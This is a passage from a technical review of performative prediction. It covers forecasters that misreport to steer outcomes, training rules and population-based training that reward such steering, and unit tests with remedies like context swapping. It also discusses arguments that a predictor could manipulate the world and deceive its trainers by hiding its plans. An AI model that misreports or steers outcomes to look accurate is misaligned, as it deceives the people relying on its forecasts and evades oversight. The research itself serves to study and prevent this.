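A forecaster can also lower its expected error by misreporting when its forecasts guide a decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for the first option instead, the decision-maker picks the second, which is easier to predict, and the expected squared error falls to 0.19. The forecast for the second option is accurate, and the false forecast is never checked because the first option isn't chosen. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, apart from degenerate ones such as a constant score, cannot guarantee correct forecasts across settings of this general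 kind.

### Simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters under the quadratic rule to see how large the errors might typically be. With two outcomes and a straight-line response, the largest inaccuracies matched the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. They fell again at steeper slopes, because almost any report was then nearly self-fulfilling.

They also generated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes. In each, a 5 × 5 matrix turned the reported probabilities into the true ones. A program searched for the performatively optimal report and compared it with the true probabilities and with the fixed point. The researchers stopped 52 runs that had not finished after two minutes, which left 948.

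| Distance from the best-scoring report | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the true probabilities | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.100 | 0.138 |
| to the fixed point | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.152 | 0.210 |

Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by the same amount gives a distance of 0.100. The general limits were loose in these worlds, exceeding the actual inaccuracy by 0.40 on average. Inaccuracy correlated less with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31) than with the distance between the fixed point, which is the honest answer, and an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41).

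The simulations show that sizeable misreporting doesn't require a specially constructed world. They can't show how much misreporting to expect in practice, because the amount of influence came from a random number generator, not from observing a real public. The simulated forecaster also knew f exactly and could search for the best report. Linear worlds have only one fixed point, except in degenerate cases, and no thresholds at which people suddenly change their behaviour.

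Real influence may be much weaker. In the Mexican credit card trial from the first section, moving the interest rate across its whole range changed the default rate by 2.5 percentage points. Suppose, generously, that a lender's forecast could move a borrower's interest rate across that range, which would give f a slope of 0.025. At the trial's default rate of 19%, the lender would get the best quadratic score by understating the risk by about 0.8 percentage points.

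### Several honest forecasts, or none

When f has more than one fixed point, honesty alone doesn't determine which one to report. Suppose workers are more willing to strike if they expect a strike to go ahead, and forecasts of 20%, 50% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. Their expected quadratic scores are 0.68, 0.50 and 0.82. A score-maximiser that reports only fixed points will announce 90%, whether or not the strike is a good idea, because that forecast makes the outcome most predictable.

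Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others, like the 50% here, never scores highest. Which of the outer fixed points scores highest depends on the rule. Under their exponential rule, it is always the one that gives the first outcome the highest probability, so the rule removes most of the dishonesty but leaves a strong incentive to steer the outcome.

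Honest forecasts can differ in score by the largest possible amount. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs a case in which a predictor's forecasts match the true chances perfectly but explain none of the variation in outcomes. When each predictor is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts produce, no other predictor has a higher expected squared error.

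At the other extreme, there may be no fixed point. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, policy-makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Every forecast is therefore wrong, but under the quadratic rule a forecast of exactly 50% scores best. That forecast does not trigger distancing, so the outbreak happens.

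Perdomo shows that randomising partly solves this problem. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 51%, an outbreak follows half the time, so the forecasts are nearly right on average. He proves that an algorithm can efficiently find randomised forecasts that pass a wide range of statistical tests, however abruptly the public responds. But someone who looked at the two forecasts separately would still see an outbreak after every forecast of 50% and none after a forecast of 51%.

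### Feedback that supports or opposes the forecast

In the concert example, a higher forecast makes the event more likely. Tsoy and colleagues also study the opposite case, in which people act against the forecast, as when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy. They compare a forecaster that minimises performative risk with a naive one that reports the last observed frequency.

The table applies their formulas to an event that would happen 70% of the time if the forecast had no influence. People react to the forecast before the outcome is known, and their response has a slope of either 0.2 or −0.2.

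| Response | Forecaster | Report | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports the forecast | naive (also honest) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.210 |
| supports the forecast | best-scoring | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.207 |
| opposes the forecast | naive | 70.0% | 62.0% | 0.242 |
| opposes the forecast | honest | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| opposes the forecast | best-scoring | 61.4% | 63.7% | 0.232 |

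When people follow the forecast, the best-scoring report is too extreme, while the naive forecaster makes no error and doesn't shift the outcome. When people oppose the forecast, the best-scoring report is too close to 50%. Understating the event's probability provokes a weaker reaction, which keeps the outcome slightly more predictable than an honest report would. The naive forecaster's report is further from the truth than the best-scoring report in this case, and it moves the event's probability further from 70%. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence can therefore shift the outcome less than one that ignores it. But if people follow the forecast with a slope of 0.5 or more, the best-scoring report is 0% or 100%, unless the event would have a probability of exactly 50% without the forecast.

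The resulting shift can be good or bad, depending on the case. Tsoy and colleagues give the example of a company that estimates how often its drug works. Patients' belief in the drug adds a placebo effect, so if the drug helps more than half of patients, the best-scoring estimate overstates its success. More patients recover as a result, but it becomes harder to tell which drug on the market is best.

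The best report also depends on when people react and how many rounds the forecaster counts. If the outcome arrives before people can react, a forecaster that counts only the current round reports honestly. One that also counts the next round misreports in the first to make the second more predictable, then reports honestly in the second. If there is no last round and people react strongly against the forecast, the best plan can be to alternate between extreme forecasts, for example sending traffic back and forth between two roads.

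These formulas assume a yes-or-no event and a linear response. Tsoy and colleagues argue that the linear model should be roughly right whenever influence is weak, because any smooth response is close to a straight line over a short enough range. When a forecaster has to estimate the event's underlying frequency from a small sample, the naive report sometimes scores better than one that tries to use the forecaster's influence.

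A predictor can still find a nearly optimal report without knowing in advance how the outcome will respond. In one simulation, Tsoy and colleagues used a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trying actions and observing their results. They did not give it the strength of the response or the event's underlying frequency. After some exploration, it settled close to the theoretical optimum, which for the values they used is a report of about 74.3% for an event that then happens 70.6% of the time.

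## Which training rules exploit a predictor's influence, and which ignore it?

In the concert example, the honest forecast is 70% and the best-scoring one is 76.7%. A predictor trained on squared error could end up at either number, depending on its update rule, the procedure that turns observed losses into changes in the predictor.

### Fitting the outcome and moving it

The expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where the true chance q equals f(p). Changing the report p affects this error in two ways. With q held fixed, the error changes at the rate 2(p − q). But q also moves, at the rate f′(p), and each unit of movement in q changes the error by 1 − 2p. The full gradient is therefore

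2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The fitting term, 2(p − f(p)), moves the report towards the true chance. The steering term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), moves the report in the direction that shifts the true chance towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer the report. For the concert, f′(p) is 0.2. At 70% the fitting term is zero and the steering term is −0.08, so a higher report would lower the error. At 76.7% the terms are 0.107 and −0.107, so they cancel. A training rule that follows the whole gradient stops at 76.7%, while one that follows only the fitting term stops at 70%.

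The same split exists for any smooth proper scoring rule. A calculation by Oesterheld and colleagues gives the gradient of the expected score as

Dg(p)ᵀ(f(p) − p) + Df(p)ᵀg(p),

where g is the slope of G, the expected score of an honest report, and D denotes a matrix of derivatives. The fitting term comes first, and it vanishes at every fixed point.

### Why ordinary training drops the steering term

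Suppose the forecaster announces p, the concert sells out (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and gradient descent adjusts p using the loss (p − y)². The outcome has already been recorded, so y is treated as a constant and the derivative is 2(p − y). At a forecast of 70%, the derivative is −0.6 if the concert sells out and 1.4 if it doesn't. Sell-outs happen 70% of the time at that forecast, so the average derivative is zero and the forecast doesn't change on average. In general, the average is 2(p − f(p)), where f(p) is the probability of a sell-out when the forecast is p. This is the fitting term alone.

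Gradient descent on samples omits the steering term because it differentiates the loss for each outcome and then averages. To include the term, it would have to average first, because the forecast's influence on outcomes shows up only in how often each one occurs.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a stop-gradient to describe training that doesn't adjust a model for its effect on the data. They write the objective as S(p, ⊥f(p)), where ⊥ leaves the value of f(p) unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. No ordinary mathematical function does both, but machine learning software provides a command for it. Engineers don't need the command in ordinary training, because a recorded outcome has no formula linking it to the forecast. This is still true when they use batches of outcomes or average over past losses.

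### Rules that bring it back

Some methods try different reports and compare the resulting scores, without differentiating the loss with respect to the report. Those scores reflect any effect the reports had on the outcome.

Policy gradients, a standard method in reinforcement learning, draw the report at random from a distribution and make high-scoring reports more likely. On average, this follows the full gradient, including the steering term. Q-learning estimates the average score that follows each possible report. If it samples reports at random, its estimate for a report p approaches S(p, f(p)), and the report with the highest estimate is the performatively optimal one. Other methods directly estimate how the outcome responds to the forecast. A forecaster that varied its reports and measured a slope of 0.2 could use that slope to compute the steering term.

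Trial and error is slow when influence is weak. The honest report and the best-scoring report differ by only 0.0027 in expected squared error, but the error on a single concert typically varies by about 0.2. The forecaster would need around 50,000 concerts for each report to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. A predictor may therefore never learn to steer, even under a training rule that rewards steering.

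Not every policy gradient rewards steering. Oesterheld and colleagues point to a decoupled version, which takes two independent draws from the predictor. In this setting, the operators would publish one draw and score the other on the outcome. The scored draw doesn't cause the outcome, so the update ignores the predictor's influence, as it would with a stop-gradient. An outer loop can also undo a stop-gradient, as the next section explains.

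### When repeated retraining settles

When engineers keep refitting a deployed model to its latest data, Perdomo and colleagues call the procedure repeated risk minimization:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is a draw from D(θₜ).

The search varies θ in the loss but holds the distribution fixed, so it ignores how the new model will change the data. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged.

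In the coin example from the first section, each refit sets θₜ₊₁ to 0.2 + 0.1θₜ. The forecast of heads for a coin with X = +1 goes from 70% to 72% and then settles at 72.2%, where θ = μ/(1 − ε). Retraining never reaches the best-scoring forecast of 75%, which has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under conditions on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, is the limit on the data's movement from the second section. The distance here is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
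- Smoothness, β, is the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least upward curvature of the loss in any direction.

Suppose two deployed models differ by one unit. Their data then differ by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this change moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Cutting the remaining distance about a thousandfold takes ten retrainings at a ratio of 0.5 and can take 66 at 0.9. Exact convergence takes infinitely many rounds, so engineers stop when the updates become small enough, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note.

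Repeated gradient descent takes one step of size η on each model's data instead of refitting fully. For step sizes up to 2/(β + γ), Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if

ε < γ / ((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

This condition is stricter than the one for full retraining. When β equals γ, it requires ε to be below 1/2 rather than below 1. But it is sufficient, not necessary, and small steps can converge when full refits diverge. Suppose people react against a forecast so strongly that f has a slope of −2. Each full refit then doubles the distance from the fixed point. A forecaster that moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest frequency reduces that distance by 30% each time.

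Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does not hold. For instance, if the loss is linear in θ, retraining can alternate forever between the two most extreme models, even when the model barely affects the data.

### Strong influence

When εβ/γ is well above 1, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable even if one exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to solve.

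Hardt shows that a simple penalty can stabilise retraining in a special case. A platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. The actual watch time is a fixed signal, such as the video's quality, plus b times the prediction. If b is 1.5, each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the fixed point by 1.5, so the predictions diverge. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss changes the multiplier to b/(1 + δ). With δ = 1, the multiplier is 0.75 and the predictions converge.

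They settle at the wrong level, however. With δ = 1 and a quality signal of one minute, the platform eventually predicts two minutes for a video that visitors watch for four. The ranking of videos is still right, which may be all the platform needs. Such errors are harder to accept in a probability forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for their purpose because the penalised score would no longer be proper, and would reward misreporting even when the forecast has no influence.

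Hardt also shows that two consecutive retrainings are enough to measure the strength of the feedback, as long as nothing else is changing. In the coin example, θ rises by 0.02 and then by 0.002. The ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.1, is the coin's ε, and an engineer can use it to calculate the stable model without further retraining. The same figure would be enough to calculate the best-scoring model, so an engineer could use it to avoid steering or to steer deliberately.

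### What no-regret learning guarantees

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) define a learner as having no regret if, over many rounds, its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model on the data that the learner's own models induced. They prove that a random choice among the models a no-regret algorithm has deployed is approximately stable, however people respond.

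This covers even the Covid example from the previous section, where an outbreak happens unless the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecaster that refits to the latest outcome alternates between 0% and 100%. If it refits to all outcomes so far, it approaches 50% and hovers there, and an outbreak follows about half of its forecasts. No single forecast would have had a lower loss on that record, so the mixture is stable, although each forecast is off by about 50 points.

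Oesterheld and colleagues set a harder standard by comparing the learner with an expert who knows the probabilities that each published forecast brings about, but not the outcome itself. The expert's best strategy is to report those probabilities. They prove that, if the response is continuous and the scores are suitably bounded, a learner has no regret against this expert exactly when its average prediction error shrinks to zero. Such a learner's forecasts may keep moving between fixed points, but if they converge, the limit is a fixed point.

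Both definitions keep the outcomes fixed when judging the alternative, which has the effect of a stop-gradient. Other researchers define regret by the outcomes the alternative would have produced. Under that definition, only a learner that approaches the performatively optimal report has no regret, so readers can't tell from the phrase "no regret" alone whether an algorithm rewards steering.

### A bank run that depends on the starting point

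None of this determines which fixed point a learner reaches when there are several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and regularly refits its forecast to the latest frequency of runs. Under a strictly proper rule, the best fit to data with frequency f(p) is f(p), so each retraining replaces p with f(p). Close to a fixed point, each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by the slope of f.

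| Fixed point | Slope of f | Effect of each retraining on a small deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | shrinks by 60% |
| 60% | 1.225 | grows by 22.5% |
| 90% | 0.64 | shrinks by 36% |

A forecast of exactly 60% is honest, but retraining carries any other forecast away from it. Two newspapers that start at 59% and 61% end up far apart:

| Retrainings | Started at 59% | Started at 61% |
|---|---|---|
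| 0 | 59% | 61% |
| 10 | 52% | 67% |
| 20 | 13% | 86% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |

Gradient descent on observed outcomes, with small steps, ends in the same places but more slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it converges locally to an interior fixed point if the response there is smaller than the ratio of the least to the greatest curvature of G at that point. With two outcomes this ratio is 1, so the slopes of 0.4 and 0.64 meet this condition, but 1.225 does not.

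The update rule favours neither a calm market nor a panic, but the starting forecast determines whether nine banks in ten are safe or nine in ten suffer a run. That forecast may come from an arbitrary initial setting or from the first dataset. If the newspaper estimated it from 100 banks with a true rate of 60%, the standard error would be about five percentage points, so chance would determine which side of the boundary it started on.

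A training rule that includes the steering term can favor one outcome over another. Honest reports of 10% and 90% earn the same quadratic score, but exaggerating the high report reduces the expected error more than exaggerating the low one. If the newspaper announces a bank run with certainty, one happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected squared error is 0.054. The best low report is about 3%, which leads to a true chance of 8% and an error of 0.078. Q-learning over all possible reports would therefore end with the newspaper announcing a certain run. A policy gradient that tries only reports near its current one could stay at the low end if it started there.

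### The easiest fixed point, and a retraction

*Predictors as Agents*, an essay from the AI alignment community, argued that even a purely predictive system would make such choices. Its example is a powerful model that predicts future video from a camera in an AI lab. The researchers consult its predictions, so an accurate model has to take their effects into account and output a fixed point. There are usually several fixed points, some easier to predict than others. For example, if the model predicts that Alice will denounce her colleague Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him, but if it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The essay concluded that the model would output whichever future scored better, and that searching over many possible futures could lead to extreme results.

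The author later added a note saying that this argument was wrong. Suppose a generative model, one that learns to produce outputs resembling its data, gives future A 70% probability and future B 30%. If its predictions come true, 70% of its new data show A and 30% show B. The model already matches these proportions, so training doesn't change them, even if B is much easier to predict. The model only becomes better at predicting the details of A.

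Training on fixed data does not reward a predictor for making an easier future more likely. Suppose, under logarithmic loss, the details of future A add 3 bits and those of future B add 1 bit. If A has a 70% chance and B 30%, the expected loss is 3.28 bits, including 0.88 bits for the uncertainty between A and B. If always predicting B made B certain, the loss would fall to 1 bit, but only because the prediction changed which future happens. With the data fixed at 70/30, raising the predicted probability of B above 30% increases the loss.

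The retraction therefore covers rules that fit a model to recorded outcomes, such as repeated retraining and gradient descent on samples. It doesn't cover policy gradients, Q-learning over reports or methods that estimate the distribution map, all of which would move this model towards B.

Even for the rules it covers, the proportions can change for other reasons. The author expected some drift, probably towards A. If each refit uses a limited sample and nothing else intervenes, the proportions change at random until only one future remains, which is A 70% of the time. The author also expected simpler fixed points to gain weight if the learning algorithm can represent them more easily.

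The argument also assumes that both predictions come true equally reliably. They did not in the tea and coffee example from the second section, and coffee took over without any steering term. If people bring about the easier future more reliably, ordinary retraining can produce the outcome the original essay predicted, but for a different reason.

### Could a trained model steer anyway?

An update rule determines which behaviour training reinforces, but not the finished model's objective. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that this limits their own results, because a model trained with the right incentives may still optimise a different objective on new predictions.

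*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a set of working notes, argues that hard prediction problems are likely to make a predictor a consequentialist. The notes define a consequentialist as a system that pursues its objective like an expected-utility maximiser and doesn't ignore any route to it, including manipulative outputs. The author grants that engineers could train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never act on its outputs during training, so manipulation would never lower its training loss. But a sufficiently general predictor would still have learned that people will act on its predictions after deployment.

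The author accepts that such a predictor wouldn't necessarily exploit this knowledge, but thinks it probably would, because training produced its general abilities only insofar as they improved its predictions. Training has shaped all of the predictor's internal decisions, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop computing, to make its predictions more accurate. If it later gains the ability to influence its data, the natural extension is to use that ability for accuracy too. The author calls this a default assumption and is much less sure of it than of a theorem.

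A commenter objected that this assumes a fully formed consequentialist and doesn't explain how gradient descent would produce one. If part of a model started giving worse predictions now to make later ones easier, its errors would raise the current loss, and training would weaken that part. The later benefit wouldn't offset this because it doesn't enter the gradient.

The author replied that a consequentialist would behave just like a harmless predictor during training, at first through ignorance and later through deception, so training would not favor the harmless one. The commenter answered that this is equally true of a model that predicts well in training and shows a picture of a paperclip afterwards, and nobody expects training to produce that. The commenter added that a model would have to go through a stage of planning imperfectly, when it would sometimes mistake training for deployment,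 sacrifice accuracy and be corrected. The commenter admitted that such corrections could also teach a model to hide its plans, but thought that dropping the plans would be easier to learn.

The commenter's argument is strong against steering that reduces accuracy, because training would penalise it whenever it appeared. It is weaker against steering that doesn't. In the bank-run example, predictions of 10% and 90% are both accurate, so training would not correct a model that chose between them on some basis other than accuracy. The original argument also has a gap, because it assumes that a model that learns to decide which inputs to attend to will also learn to influence the world. Training rewards the first because it improves predictions on a fixed dataset, but influencing the world doesn't improve those predictions, so the assumption is a guess about how models generalise.

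A model that does reason about its influence might still report honestly. Oesterheld and colleagues compare two ways it could do this reasoning. If it takes the outcome's probabilities as given, matches its report to them and then updates them in light of the report, it can settle only on a fixed point. If it treats the outcome as a consequence of its report and picks the best combination of the two, it gives the performatively optimal report. When forecasts don't affect outcomes, both methods lead to the same report, so training on such cases can't favour one over the other.

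## When do learners meant to be short-sighted trade accuracy now for easier data later?

Gradient descent on recorded outcomes does not reward a predictor for making later data easier to predict. But engineers also compare models by their results and keep the best ones, and those results can include the benefits of earlier shifts in the data. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a University of Cambridge seminar notice, gives the example of a program that predicts when someone will want coffee. The program learns that the person has coffee in the morning. It then learns to wake them when they try to sleep in, which makes its prediction more accurate.

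Krueger and colleagues tested whether standard training methods can lead learners that are meant to be myopic to accept a worse result now for a better one later. They built two "unit tests", tiny environments where this trade is possible, and a learner passes if it does not make it. The learners are far too simple to plan, so the tests show what a training procedure rewards, not what a model aims at. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which proposes running one of the tests on language models, likewise notes that the test is basically for evaluating learning algorithms, not models.

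### A false prediction that removes noise

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers at every step. Both are drawn from bell curves centred on zero, so zero is the best guess for each. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero.

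A learner that always predicts zero for both numbers has an expected squared error of σ² + 1 per step. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to its error on that number, but removes the σ² error on the first number at the next step. Its total error settles at about 1.25 per step, which is lower than the first learner's whenever σ² is above 0.25. If σ² is 1, the total falls from 2 to about 1.25.

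This reduction in loss appears only at the next step, so it does not affect the current gradient, and gradient descent pushes any positive prediction for the second number back towards zero. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never failed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T training steps, PBT ranks the learners by performance and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. Because PBT copies the learners' parameters, it can directly spread a particular prediction.

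PBT ranked learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. If a learner had predicted more than 0.5 for the second number on the step before, its first number had no noise on the last step, so it tended to rank higher. With large populations, PBT often produced learners that kept predicting above 0.5, even though gradient descent was still pushing those predictions down. A stop-gradient would not have prevented this, because PBT compares losses and doesn't use their gradients.

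### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
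| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by one point. Steady defection earns −1/2 per step, and steady cooperation earns 0. A learner that weights the next reward by a discount factor γ gains from cooperating if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so a myopic learner should always defect, and they count defecting as passing the test.

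The learner's policy was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. Learners trained with REINFORCE, an ordinary policy gradient method, passed the test by defecting. When the researchers added population-based training (PBT), many learners cooperated instead.

In tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. A larger population is more likely to include an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, which PBT then copies. With shorter intervals, PBT runs more often, and gradient descent presumably has less time to turn the copies back into defectors.

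### Why selection on a single step can favour cooperation

PBT might favour cooperation because it evaluates learners over a longer period than their own training does. But learners also cooperated at T = 1, when PBT ranked and copied them after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggested that PBT was also exploiting a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state left by its previous move.

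Suppose a learner cooperates with probability c at every step. Its previous move was cooperation with probability c, which is worth one point now. Cooperating now costs it half a point, again with probability c. Its expected reward on any single step is therefore

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2,

which rises with c. Even a single step's reward says something about how the learner played before.

In the paper's example of this, five learners always cooperate until one starts defecting. The table shows the example through to its end, with no gradient descent and with PBT copying one learner onto another after each step.

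| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copy made after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 onto 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 onto 1 (no change) |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 1 (no change) |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 onto 2 |

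Defection spreads to a second learner, but after the fifth step no learner defects. But the same rule also preserves defection. If all five learners defect and one switches to cooperating, the cooperator earns −1 on its first step and PBT overwrites it immediately. In this simplified version, selection preserves whichever policy is already common. That may be one reason cooperation needed large populations, which start with a wider range of policies.

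Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the effect of a longer scoring period from that of correlation. In one, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation emerged only when T was greater than 1. T matters because, if two learners start from the same state, one that always cooperates earns T/2 − 1 points more over T steps than one that always defects. The cooperator is half a point behind at T = 1, level at T = 2 and four points ahead at T = 10. The experiment also shows that the problem is not specific to PBT.

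The other control removed the outer loop altogether.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

In this control, the learner used Q-learning, again with a discount factor of zero. It usually chose the move with the higher average reward so far, and on 10% of steps it chose at random.

If the previous move were equally often cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But Q-learning tends to repeat the same move, so most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, while most of its defections follow defection and earn −1/2. Cooperation can then look as good as defection on average, even though defecting would have earned more on every step.

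In three of the first five experiments Krueger and colleagues present, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, ten learners mostly cooperated. The researchers started every run by giving the learner one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and setting its previous move to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always came to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a myopic algorithm can act non-myopically without an outer loop, but not that it is likely to.

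In the cooperating runs, the averages for both moves stayed near −0.07. A learner that cooperates a fraction c of the time earns (c − 1)/2 per step, so a reward of −0.07 implies that c is 86%, which matches the observed behaviour. While the learner is cooperating, its occasional random defections earn 1/2, which raises the average for defecting until it exceeds the average for cooperating. The learner then starts to defect. Its first defection earns 1/2, but the next ones earn −1/2, so the average for defecting falls and the learner goes back to cooperating, which keeps the two averages close together.

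*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies settings in which rewards depend directly on a learner's policy as well as its action. It proves that a learner that chooses by estimated action values can converge only to a policy whose actions are the best ones given that policy. In the unit test, defecting is always better by half a point, so only constant defection meets this condition. A cooperating learner therefore has to keep switching between cooperating and defecting, which helps explain why these runs never settle. The share of steps on which it cooperates can still level off.

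*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. That would suit a designer who wants the highest long-run reward, but in the unit test it would favour cooperation and defeat the purpose of making the learner short-sighted.

### Evidence from pricing algorithms

Economists have studied the same correlation because it might help pricing algorithms keep prices high without an agreement between firms. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analysed two separate Q-learners playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The learners explored independently, but their estimates became linked because each one's reward depended on both players' moves. They mostly cooperated, with recurring periods of defection.

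Their theory predicts that this can happen when exploration is rare enough and the learners start from suitable estimates. With the payoffs from the unit test, exploration must be below about 29%. At the 10% rate that Krueger and colleagues used, the formula predicts cooperation on about 89% of steps, within the range they observed. The match is encouraging but not conclusive, because the theory describes two learners that start with identical estimates and update them in very small steps.

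Later work suggests that such cooperation may be temporary. Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that, for a class of games including the prisoner's dilemma, only defection survives in the long run as exploration becomes rare, though getting there can take an extremely long time. In their simulations, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation in games with incentives like those of the unit test, so myopia appears to weaken the effect. Their proof assumes that learning steps stay above a minimum size, whereas the unit test's learner takes smaller and smaller steps as its averages cover more data. Krueger and colleagues still saw cooperation after 50,000 steps but did not prove that it would last.

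The correlation also depends on what the algorithm can observe and which estimates it updates. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes partial cooperation of this kind as an artifact of learners without memory. If the learner in the unit test could see its previous move, it could keep separate averages for each previous move, and defecting would have the better average in both cases.

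Another remedy is to update the estimates for every move at the same rate, including moves the learner did not make. Banchio and Mantegazza show that this removes the cooperative pattern in the games they study, and Xu and Zhao show the same in theirs. In the unit test, the algorithm would have to calculate what each move would have earned after the actual previous move. Defecting would then earn half a point more in every comparison.

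### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also tested PBT in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article they will click, and the service puts one article at the top. The simulation has a built-in drift in users' interests, as the second section explained. Users of the same type as the one who arrived also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether PBT would increase these shifts.

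The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, then repeated every trial with the same random seeds but without PBT. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones. It didn't tune any settings in this experiment.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of users both drifted faster. Interests also changed more overall. The mix typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

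Faster drift alone does not show that PBT rewarded drift, because PBT could also speed up drift just by spreading better predictors. A more accurate recommender more often puts articles that users already like at the top, which in this simulation also makes those users more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. The PBT recommenders caused less drift than the others below about 60% accuracy and more drift above it. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive that PBT had revealed.

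The comparison supports their conclusion but doesn't settle it. Accuracy in this simulation depends on both the recommender's skill and how predictable the users have become, so two recommenders with equal accuracy may not be equally good predictors. The result also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The researchers suspect that if interests change too quickly, recommenders must keep relearning the task, which leaves the outer loop little chance to benefit from the drift.

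### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than T, the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons of the learners, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison.

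In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the extra point now goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperation therefore helps a competitor in the ranking. Likewise, in the supervised test, a false prediction would remove the noise from another learner's data. The method assumes that the copies do not affect one another.

Context swapping brought failures in both unit tests down to nearly the level without PBT. With it, no Q-learning run settled into mostly cooperative behaviour. It worked less well for small populations with very short intervals. With ten learners and T = 1, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. This may be because frequent copying soon makes the learners in a small population nearly identical. The learner that benefits from cooperation is then often a copy of the one that cooperated, so cooperating no longer puts that policy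 at a disadvantage.

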